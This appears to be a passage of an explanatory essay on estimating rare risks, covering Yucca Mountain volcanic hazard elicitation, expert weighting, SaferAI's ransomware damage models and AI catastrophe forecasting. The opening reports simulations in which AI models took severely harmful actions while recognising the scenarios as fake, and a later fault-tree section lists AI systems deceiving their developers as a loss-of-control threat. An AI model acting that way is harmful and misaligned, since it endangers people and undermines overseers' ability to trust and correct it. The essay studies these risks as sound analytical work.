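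Measuring a trend requires running the same test on each model, as Anthropic did in its simulations. With 150 runs per model, the fall in the rate of severely harmful actions from 82% to 33% is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance. These trends are in simulated behaviour, and the models took severely harmful actions only while correctly describing some part of the situation as fake.

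Such tests can also support an estimate of the absolute rate of a defined kind of misbehaviour under defined conditions, but not of the rate of catastrophe. For that, the record alone provides at most a zero-failure bound. None of the 481 million records that Anthropic searched contained a catastrophe, which puts the upper limit at about one in 160 million per record. At exactly that rate, the next 481 million would contain three catastrophes on average. Even this limit assumes that future models will behave like past ones and have similar tasks and access to the outside world.

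## Yucca Mountain and the elicitation of expert probabilities

When a record without failures sets an upper limit on a risk that is too high to be useful, analysts often ask specialists to estimate the probability instead. A well-documented example is the chance that a volcano would disturb nuclear waste buried at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert. In 1978 the US government began to consider the ridge as a site for tunnels that would hold the waste for many thousands of years. Rechard, Freeze and Perry (2013), in *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, count seven small volcanic cones less than 1.6 million years old between 8 and 47 km from the planned repository.

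None of those cones could damage the repository from that distance, but a new volcano might form closer. Magma rises through cracks in the rock in upright sheets called dikes. A dike through the tunnels could break the waste containers and carry radioactive material to the surface.

Federal rules let the safety analysis leave out any event with less than a one in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ a year. For an event above this cut-off, analysts had to calculate the radiation dose it might cause, unless they could show that the effect would be small. The estimated probability of a volcanic event could therefore determine whether anyone had to study the consequences of an eruption, but it could not block the repository by itself. According to Rechard and colleagues, the earliest estimate was just above the cut-off.

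Geologists could not tell from the rock alone whether dikes are rare enough to fall below the cut-off. The rock chosen for the waste is about 13 million years old, and they have detected no dike within the repository's outline. The zero-failure bound from that record is still about 230 dikes per billion years, 23 times the cut-off.

### The 1996 panel

The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the repository, paid for an expert elicitation that took about 18 months. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes the procedure. Most formal elicitations follow much the same order. The organisers define the quantity, choose and train the experts, ask them for ranges, have them record their reasons, and combine the answers.

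The panel estimated how often per year, over the next 10,000 years, a volcanic event would cross the repository's outline. When the analysts defined each future event as a point on the map instead of a dike that might be kilometres long, the panel's combined mean fell from 15 to 5.7 per billion years, which is below the cut-off.

To choose the panel, the organisers asked 22 earth scientists for nominations and considered more than 70 people. They invited 17. Ten accepted, three declined because of possible conflicts of interest, and four were too busy. The ten experts attended four workshops and went on two field trips to the volcanoes. Researchers with rival theories presented their data, and the experts had to weigh all the theories, including any they had published themselves.

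A specialist in decision analysis gave the panel half a day of training in probability. When people give a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, they usually make it too narrow. One cause is anchoring, in which people start from a first guess and adjust it too little. Training only partly corrects this. In an experiment by the decision researchers Alpert and Raiffa, students gave ranges that should have missed the true answer 2% of the time but missed it more than a third of the time before training and about a fifth afterwards.

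Interviewers usually ask for quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below their 5% quantile and a 5% chance that it is above their 95% quantile. Many interviewers ask for these extremes before the middle value to keep the expert from anchoring on a best guess.

Nobody at Yucca Mountain had to produce a figure as small as 10⁻⁸ directly. In two-day interviews, the experts answered smaller questions, such as how many eruptions had formed each old volcano, how many volcanoes lay hidden under sediment, where new ones could appear and how long their dikes would be. The analysts then divided the map into squares one kilometre wide and added up the risk from each:

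dikes through the repository per year = Σ (volcanic events per year in the square) × P(an event there reaches the repository)

Experts who thought several theories might be true gave each one a weight, and the analysts repeated the calculation for every combination. Each expert's result was therefore a set of degrees of belief about a long-run frequency.

The interviewers took the notes, which left the experts free to think. Each expert then revised a written account of their reasons through several drafts. At the last workshop, the experts challenged one another's results and could still change their own. Finally, the organisers averaged the ten distributions with equal weights.

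### Ten answers around one cut-off

The table shows how many times in a billion years each expert expected a dike to cross the repository. The cut-off is ten.

| Expert | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.09 to 4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.7 to 18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 1.0 to 15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.3 to 31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.7 to 35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
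| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
| Combined | 15 | 0.5 to 49 |

Four means are below the cut-off and six above it, and the highest is about 20 times the lowest. Nine of the ten experts gave ranges that include the cut-off, so they thought the true frequency could be on either side. The exception was Duffield, who relied heavily on the recent past and expected new volcanoes mainly in Crater Flat, the valley west of the mountain.

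The combined mean is equivalent to a 1-in-6,700 chance over 10,000 years, and volcanic events stayed in the safety analysis. The mean depends most on the highest estimates. Hackett's and Thompson's estimates together account for 43% of it, and the four lowest estimates account for 15%.

Coppersmith and Perman checked whether another panel would have given a different answer. They simulated 1,000 panels by drawing ten experts at random from the actual ten, so that one expert could appear several times. They concluded that the result was stable, because only about a third of the uncertainty came from disagreement between the experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, especially about the eruption rate, because there were so few eruptions to count.

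However, the combined mean was only 1.5 times the cut-off, so a modest change could have reversed the decision. Resampling the ten published means in the same way puts the combined mean below the cut-off about 7% of the time. The check also assumes that other volcanologists would resemble these ten, so it could not reveal a mistake they all made.

In 1999 an aerial magnetic survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the panel had allowed for. The department convened a second panel in 2004 and drilled to check. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried volcanic rock was more than five million years old. The youngest buried volcanoes were about 3.9 million years old and 20 to 25 km south of the mountain, and there were no volcanoes that young to the east.

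The second panel's mean was slightly higher than the first panel's, its median was slightly lower, and its 90% range was wider, from about 0.6 to 100 per billion years. The top of the range had doubled even though drilling had ruled out some of the most worrying possibilities. The second panel had considered more theories about where and how volcanoes form, which suggests that the 1996 range was too narrow.

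The two panels' means were similar, which is some evidence that the procedure gives repeatable results. According to USGS (2009), a US Geological Survey review of such panels, the eight experts on the second panel made completely new assessments. But the same team organised both studies, and agreement between the panels doesn't show that their estimates are correct.

The government stopped funding the project in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later found that the design would meet the safety rules for a million years after closure, as Power Magazine's *NRC Deems Nuclear Waste Storage at Yucca Mountain Safe* reports.

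### Weighting experts by a test

The organisers gave the experts equal weight because they had chosen them carefully, supplied them all with the same data and let them challenge one another. The experts agreed with the equal weighting. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts instead. In his classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer a set of questions from their own field, often ten or more. The organisers know the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts do not.

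For each question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and the actual shares over *N* questions *s*₁ to *s*₄. The mismatch is

*D* = 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a good match.

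An expert could achieve good calibration with very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how much the answers narrow things down. If *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that lies in interval *i*, the information score for one question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

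Suppose two experts answer 20 questions, and each answer could plausibly lie between 0 and 100. For simplicity, each expert gives the same quantiles for every question.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in each interval | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
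| Product | 0.19 | 0.00024 |

The confident expert is almost eight times as informative as the cautious one, but half the true answers fell outside the confident expert's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. The cautious expert therefore gets 99.9% of the weight.

Such a test could have changed the decision at Yucca Mountain. If only the four experts with the lowest means had been counted, with equal weight, the combined mean would have been 5.4 per billion years. If only the other six had been counted, again with equal weight, it would have been 21 per billion years.

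### What the validation studies found

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 33 elicitations from 2006 to 2015. They first scored both methods on the questions that had set the weights, and performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33. This was an easy test because the weights already reflected those answers. They then set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting did better in 26 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the methods were equally good. In an earlier, smaller check, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found that it did better in nine of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five.

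Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back, its forecasts scored about twice as high on information as those from equal weighting, but only about three quarters as high on calibration. Multiplying the two scores therefore favors performance weighting. A regulator who needs to know how bad a risk could be might reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated ranges from equal weighting.

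The case for testing experts is stronger than the case for any particular way of weighting them. In a later paper, Colson and Cooke reported that 227 of the 320 experts in these studies failed a standard statistical test of calibration. The organisers of an elicitation can't tell which of their experts would fail unless they ask them questions with known answers.

### From answerable questions to an unseen event

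These validation studies show that accuracy on some answerable questions helps predict accuracy on others. To use the scores at a site like Yucca Mountain, analysts must also assume that this accuracy carries over to an event nobody has seen.

Some of the best evidence for this assumption comes from Soufrière Hills, an active volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where scientists have used structured elicitation since the 1990s. Wadge and Aspinall (2014) compared forecasts of up to a year ahead with what the volcano then did. More than 80% of the forecasts that mattered most for people's safety were better than a simple baseline. But those scientists were watching one active volcano and soon learned whether they had been right, which nobody can do with a forecast for the next 10,000 years.

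The scores are also a poor guide to how well an expert judges very small probabilities, because they depend on how often the true answers fall outside the expert's 5% and 95% quantiles. An expert could do well on that test and still misjudge a one in 10,000 chance by a factor of 100. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 30,000 estimates of one in 10,000, with none of the events occurring, to show that the expert's estimates were not too low.

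Even for ordinary ranges, ten questions are too few to detect overconfidence reliably. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

Experts have to extrapolate less when the problem is broken into parts. Organisers could test a volcanologist on the lengths of dikes elsewhere, or on the age of a buried volcano before anyone drills into it. They cannot test a judgement about whether the zone where new volcanoes may form includes the repository, and several of the Yucca Mountain estimates depended heavily on that judgement. People who estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks have fewer parts they can measure.

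### Mistakes that a panel shares

Averaging reduces the experts' errors only so far as those errors differ. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

With ten experts and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.55σ². Two independent experts would give a lower variance, 0.5σ², and adding more experts with that correlation could never bring the panel's variance below this value. A shared error limits the value of a large panel just as a common-cause failure limits the value of extra pumps.

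Shared training is one reason experts' judgments can be correlated. USGS observes that only five or six specialists lead the US field of earthquake ground motion, and that the same people have appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. Panelists drawn from such a small group may have learned the same theories from the same teachers.

The Yucca Mountain organisers deliberately gave all the experts the same evidence. This prevented disagreements due to ignorance, but it also meant that the whole panel lacked the 1999 magnetic survey.

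Anchoring may have affected the panel as a group. Crowe had been publishing volcanic hazard estimates for the site since 1982, and the organisers gave the other experts his 1995 review. The earliest estimate was just above the cut-off, and so was the panel's mean. The experts may have drawn similar conclusions from similar evidence, or they may have stayed close to figures they had already seen. They also saw the combined result before finalising their own answers. Cooke's test would not remove an error about future volcanoes that all the experts shared, because they could still score well on questions about past ones.

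Defenders of elicitation reply that the other methods depend on judgement too. Coppersmith and Perman point out that experts' judgement enters every technical assessment, often without being recorded. The Reactor Safety Study's square root was a judgement, and so were the probabilities that differed a hundredfold between two analyses of the Browns Ferry fire. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which two estimates of the risk that influenza research might start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured elicitation.

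The reply is a good reason to prefer judgements that others can inspect, but does not show that the resulting number is accurate. A critic who thinks Duffield was wrong to concentrate future volcanoes in Crater Flat can read his reasons, remove his estimate and find that the combined mean rises only from 15 to 16 per billion years.

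## Models of AI-assisted attacks filled in with expert estimates

Researchers who study AI-assisted attacks now split a question that nobody can answer into smaller ones, as the geologists at Yucca Mountain did. SaferAI, a research organisation, has built nine models of cyberattacks, from invoice fraud by amateurs to spying by a leading state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from each kind of attack and how much AI adds to it.

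SaferAI wants estimates of harm to partly replace capability thresholds. Its paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system's test scores are only an input to a risk estimate. A system that scores well on hacking tests may still do little damage if few criminals use it.

### A ransomware model without AI

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts 560 possible combinations from SaferAI's lists. The researchers removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favoured attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to make easier.

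In one of the nine scenarios, a gang of about ten professionals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its web software. The gang steals data, encrypts the company's files, and demands money to restore the files and keep the data secret. The model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI. To count the gangs, they started with about 700 criminal partners of the main ransomware services. They assumed that roughly a third were gangs of this size, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs that did both got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs.

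The 29% comes from a survey of victims, but the other shares are much less certain. Published figures for how often ransomware attacks involve data theft ranged from 30% to 96%. The researchers used 40% for gangs that both steal and encrypt data because one source's figure fit the question most directly. Using 80% would have doubled the final damage estimate.

The model uses 200 attempts per gang per year, based on three estimates: 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together. The estimate of 350 was calculated by assuming that one attempt in ten succeeds, but the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%. At that rate, the same records would imply nearly 550 attempts.

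The success rate is the product of nine steps, and each step's probability assumes that the one before it succeeded.

| Step | Most likely chance of success | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Run malicious software | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Find the valuable data and systems | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
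| Collect the data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keep control of the malicious software | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60% to 90% |

Attackers do not publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet, so nobody has good statistics for most of these steps. The researchers instead used related facts, such as that few small companies encrypt their own data, to judge how often an attacker would fail. An attack would succeed 0.1% of the time if the chance of success at every step were at the bottom of its range, and 43% of the time if it were at the top.

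The figures for damage come closer to measurement. A survey put the average cost of recovery at about $650,000. Other sources suggest that about 30% of victims pay, and the researchers estimated an average payment of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. The whole calculation is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This estimate can be compared with recorded ransom payments, unlike an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. In the model, about 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned the same amount per person, the total would be about $600 million. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. The totals are reassuringly close, although the figure of 3,000 people comes from the same assumptions as the number of gangs.

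SaferAI also tested whether its outside reviewer was paying attention. The researchers sent him 12 probabilities to check, after replacing three with false values and inventing reasons to support them. He objected to all three, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who starts from a finished model may still stay too close to its numbers.

### Adding AI

Nobody had measured how much AI changes these factors, so SaferAI looked for test scores that might indicate it. The researchers chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from more than 20. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They matched each factor to the benchmark that seemed more relevant, but the match was sometimes poor. For ransom negotiations, they used Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, and conceded that neither benchmark was ideal.

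SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to link the scores to the factors, and nine took part. A typical question asked how likely a gang would be to complete a certain step if it had full use of an AI system that could solve one benchmark task but nothing harder. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each specialist had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the specialist's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The specialists then discussed their answers and gave a second set.

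This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for a single scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the nine people.

The figures in the table come from multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values in the same way as in the calculation without AI. The middle column is for the best AI of late 2025, and the last column is for a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

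| Factor | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage | About $100 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

With late-2025 AI, an attack's chance of success rises by about 70%, while the other factors rise by 8% to 20%. Most of the added damage therefore comes from attacks that would otherwise have failed.

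A table of best guesses leaves out the uncertainty, so SaferAI combined the experts' full ranges by simulation. The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. Drawing all the values from the same expert matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others.

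| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely damage almost doubles between the two rows, but within the first row the highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. A risk threshold of $500 million a year would fall well inside both ranges.

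The $103 million here is close to the $102 million calculated without AI, but this does not mean that AI added nothing. The most likely value of a product can differ greatly from the product of the most likely values when the ranges are wide and lopsided.

The human specialists expected AI to add much more damage than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities for the attack steps differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts were also less consistent. They sometimes expected less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though they were told that it could solve all the easier ones too.

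In two of the nine scenarios, one about ransomware attacks on large companies and the other about spying, the estimated damage fell when attackers had late-2025 AI. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that the drop also came from how the simulated experts described their uncertainty. The ranges without AI had long tails of high values. The simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more even ranges, which lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed.

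Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities, which is also the best use of nuclear fault trees. In SaferAI's models, however, the human and simulated experts disagree most about the factors with the least data, so errors could easily change the ranking of the risks.

### Many small guesses or one large one

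When SaferAI presented the method online, a critic asked whether its detail made the answer any better. He suspected that specialists would do better if they learned what an AI system could do and then estimated the yearly damage directly.

His main reason was that the factors affect one another. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more gangs will try it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. A specialist who estimates the total can allow for these effects, but SaferAI's model keeps defences fixed and multiplies factors that experts estimated separately.

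SaferAI's researchers replied that specialists find narrow questions easier to think about, and that specialists asked for the overall risk might each imagine a different attack. The researchers also cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people gave better estimates after splitting a question into parts, though they were unsure whether those results applied to AI. Separate estimates, unlike a single overall guess, also show which factor contributes most to the risk.

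The critic was not persuaded by the argument about agreement, because specialists who agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers chose how to combine the parts, so the calculation hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that some disagreement about totals comes from people picturing different scenarios, and that asking narrow questions prevents this.

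However, they conceded that multiplying the parts might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions, and that they had not compared the two approaches. An organiser could compare them fairly easily for ransomware by checking both kinds of forecast against the losses that occur every year. Neither kind can be checked this way for an attack that has never happened.

### Networks, bands and a fault tree

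Other researchers have tried to represent the links between factors using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, compares SaferAI's models with a network by Jackson's group that includes defences and more of the links between factors.

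An invented example shows why the connections matter. Suppose that an attack has two steps and that both depend on whether an AI system can find new software flaws. If it can, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it can't, each succeeds 10% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so each step succeeds half the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives the attack a 25% chance. The correct figure is

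(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 41%

This is the attacker's version of a common-cause failure. SaferAI partly accounts for it by making many of the factors depend on benchmark scores. But Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified.

Networks can require many probabilities, most of which specialists would have to supply. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other, which was the critic's main concern.

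Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Where SaferAI selects a few scenarios, they go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each hazard they trace possible routes to harm in both directions. As Murray and colleagues describe it, their formula for likelihood is

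P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose a broad band for each likelihood instead of an exact figure, and the bands span orders of magnitude. Bands reflect the assessors' uncertainty better than exact figures would, but they make it hard to tell whether a risk exceeds a threshold. If each of the three terms could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Tests can provide evidence about the first term, but the other two depend on what people will do and how well society can defend itself.

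A fault-tree study from June 2026 estimated the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It listed six threats, such as an AI system that improves itself or one that deceives its developers, and gave each threat two or three barriers. It multiplied the chance of each threat by the chance that all its barriers would fail, then added the six results to get 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

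That range is far too narrow. The inputs came from published opinions, most of them very uncertain. The study gave the threats starting probabilities of roughly 5% to 30% and the barriers failure probabilities of roughly 30% to 80%. But the simulation drew each value independently, so a high value for one barrier was usually paired with a low value for another, and the errors largely cancelled out.

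Real errors in the estimates may all be in the same direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that each threat has a 15% chance of arising and every barrier fails half the time. The total probability is then about 13%, close to the study's answer. It drops to 3% if every barrier fails 30% of the time and rises to 48% if every barrier fails 80% of the time. In the study's own test, setting all six starting probabilities low gave 8.2% and setting them all high gave 17.9%, both outside its stated 90% range.

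Some barriers are also the same measure listed several times. Limits on computing power appear under three threats, as do techniques for keeping AI systems to their intended goals. If either measure fails, it fails under all three threats. The study presents its result's resemblance to expert estimates as reassuring, but its inputs came from the same literature as those estimates.

| Method | Inputs with measurements behind them | Inputs that are judgements |
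|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's ransomware model | Recovery costs, share of victims who pay, benchmark scores | Number of gangs, most attack steps, every effect of AI |
| Bayesian network with defences | Possibly test results and incident records | Most of the probability tables |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' bands | Tests of whether a capability exists | Chance of misuse, chance of harm |
| Loss-of-control fault tree | None | All |

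### One input from a laboratory

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of AI on one step of an attack by running a controlled trial. Some participants can use AI for a task, others do it without AI, and the researchers compare how many in each group succeed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. In a model of a biological attack, this result could replace a guess about how much AI helps an untrained person with laboratory work.

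AI may still have had an effect that the trial was too small to detect. Suppose the trial split the novices evenly and 5% succeeded without AI (an invented rate). If AI had doubled that rate to 10%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time. An analyst should therefore enter a range that includes some benefit from AI.

Trial results also go out of date. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks partly because a trial's results apply only to the AI systems tested, whereas researchers can run a benchmark cheaply on each new system. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had released stronger models. Some trials are also impossible to run, such as one that would recruit a state's best hackers and assign half of them to work without AI.

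The rest of the model still depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical result, in which AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He then estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. That estimate depends on how many such people would ever try and whether they would get past the remaining obstacles, which have to be judged because no laboratory trial can measure them.

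### What the experts have predicted

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasons in between. In late 2025 the experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights.

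The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. The highest average estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safety measures, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures are hard to turn into one probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

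1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the categories overlap. An AI-designed biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the experts may have counted the same disaster several times. If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

The definition of catastrophe adds to the difficulty because a loss of $100 billion is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Some estimates already put the yearly cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions. An expert thinking about money could give a far higher answer than one thinking about deaths, even if they agreed about what would happen. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how precisely the study measured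 the panel's average opinion.

Such disagreements can be hard to resolve. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasts. The two groups still disagreed after debating each other's arguments. Saeri and colleagues quote the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century as roughly 3%, but no single figure represents both groups.

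People can check forecasts of AI progress much sooner. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

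This is a good reason to distrust a low risk estimate that depends on slow progress, but a much weaker reason to trust the AI experts' own estimates of catastrophe. In Wisakanto and colleagues' formula, progress mainly affects the first term, the probability that a capability exists. If one forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 45% chance of existing by some date and another correctly gives it 90%, that accounts for a twofold difference in risk. They could still disagree a hundredfold about whether anyone would misuse it and whether defences would hold, and a good record of forecasting test scores or revenue is no evidence about either.

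Forecasts of a rare catastrophe take a long time to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance within five years and another gives it 20%. If five years pass without one, an observer who began by trusting both equally should now be 55% confident in the first and 45% in the second. By contrast, a forecast of revenue or a test score can turn out clearly wrong within a year.

### Catastrophes missing from the list

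The models described so far leave out any catastrophe that nobody thought to list, and SaferAI's method works especially poorly for new kinds of attack. It estimates how much AI multiplies an existing rate, but if hobbyists have never attacked a uranium plant, that rate is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. Murray and colleagues accept that attacks nobody has thought of need a different method.

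*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes that have never happened. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Risk analysts tend to work from the first group. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Repeating the exercise would move more events out of the third group.

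They use a standard insurance model in which catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and *Zᵢ* is the loss from each, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

The expected yearly loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. In an invented example, a team writes ten different scenarios, and underwriters give each a one in 1,000 chance per year and a cost of $50 billion. Together they add $500 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who used only past events would have put their contribution at zero.

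The teams are kept separate so that good storytelling doesn't raise the probability estimates. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as told, which a writer who has spent weeks on a scenario will find hard to notice. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to reduce some fears as well as reveal neglected dangers.

The process is modeled on a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered, and the government had specified the place, time and wind, so the insurers could estimate the losses from a disaster that had never occurred.

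But the government told the insurers to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they did not have to estimate how likely that was. Their policy records would not have helped them do so. The exercise is a good precedent for estimating the cost of an imagined AI catastrophe, but a much weaker one for estimating its probability.

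## Dutch sea defences and extreme value theory

The insurers in the Atlanta exercise had no data on how often such an attack might happen. Flood engineers have more data, because the sea often rises unusually high without causing a disaster. They can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from those lesser extremes to larger ones. Researchers have also applied the theory to the outputs of language models.

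The Dutch came to depend on extrapolating beyond recorded floods after 1 February 1953, when a North Sea storm broke dikes across the south-west of the country and 1,835 people died. At Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 m above the national datum, which is close to mean sea level. The previous record there was 3.28 m, set in 1894. According to *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956), engineers had long built dikes to withstand the highest flood seen so far. This rule gives no protection against a higher flood. Van Dantzig's institute advised the government after the disaster.

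### Five metres at Hook of Holland

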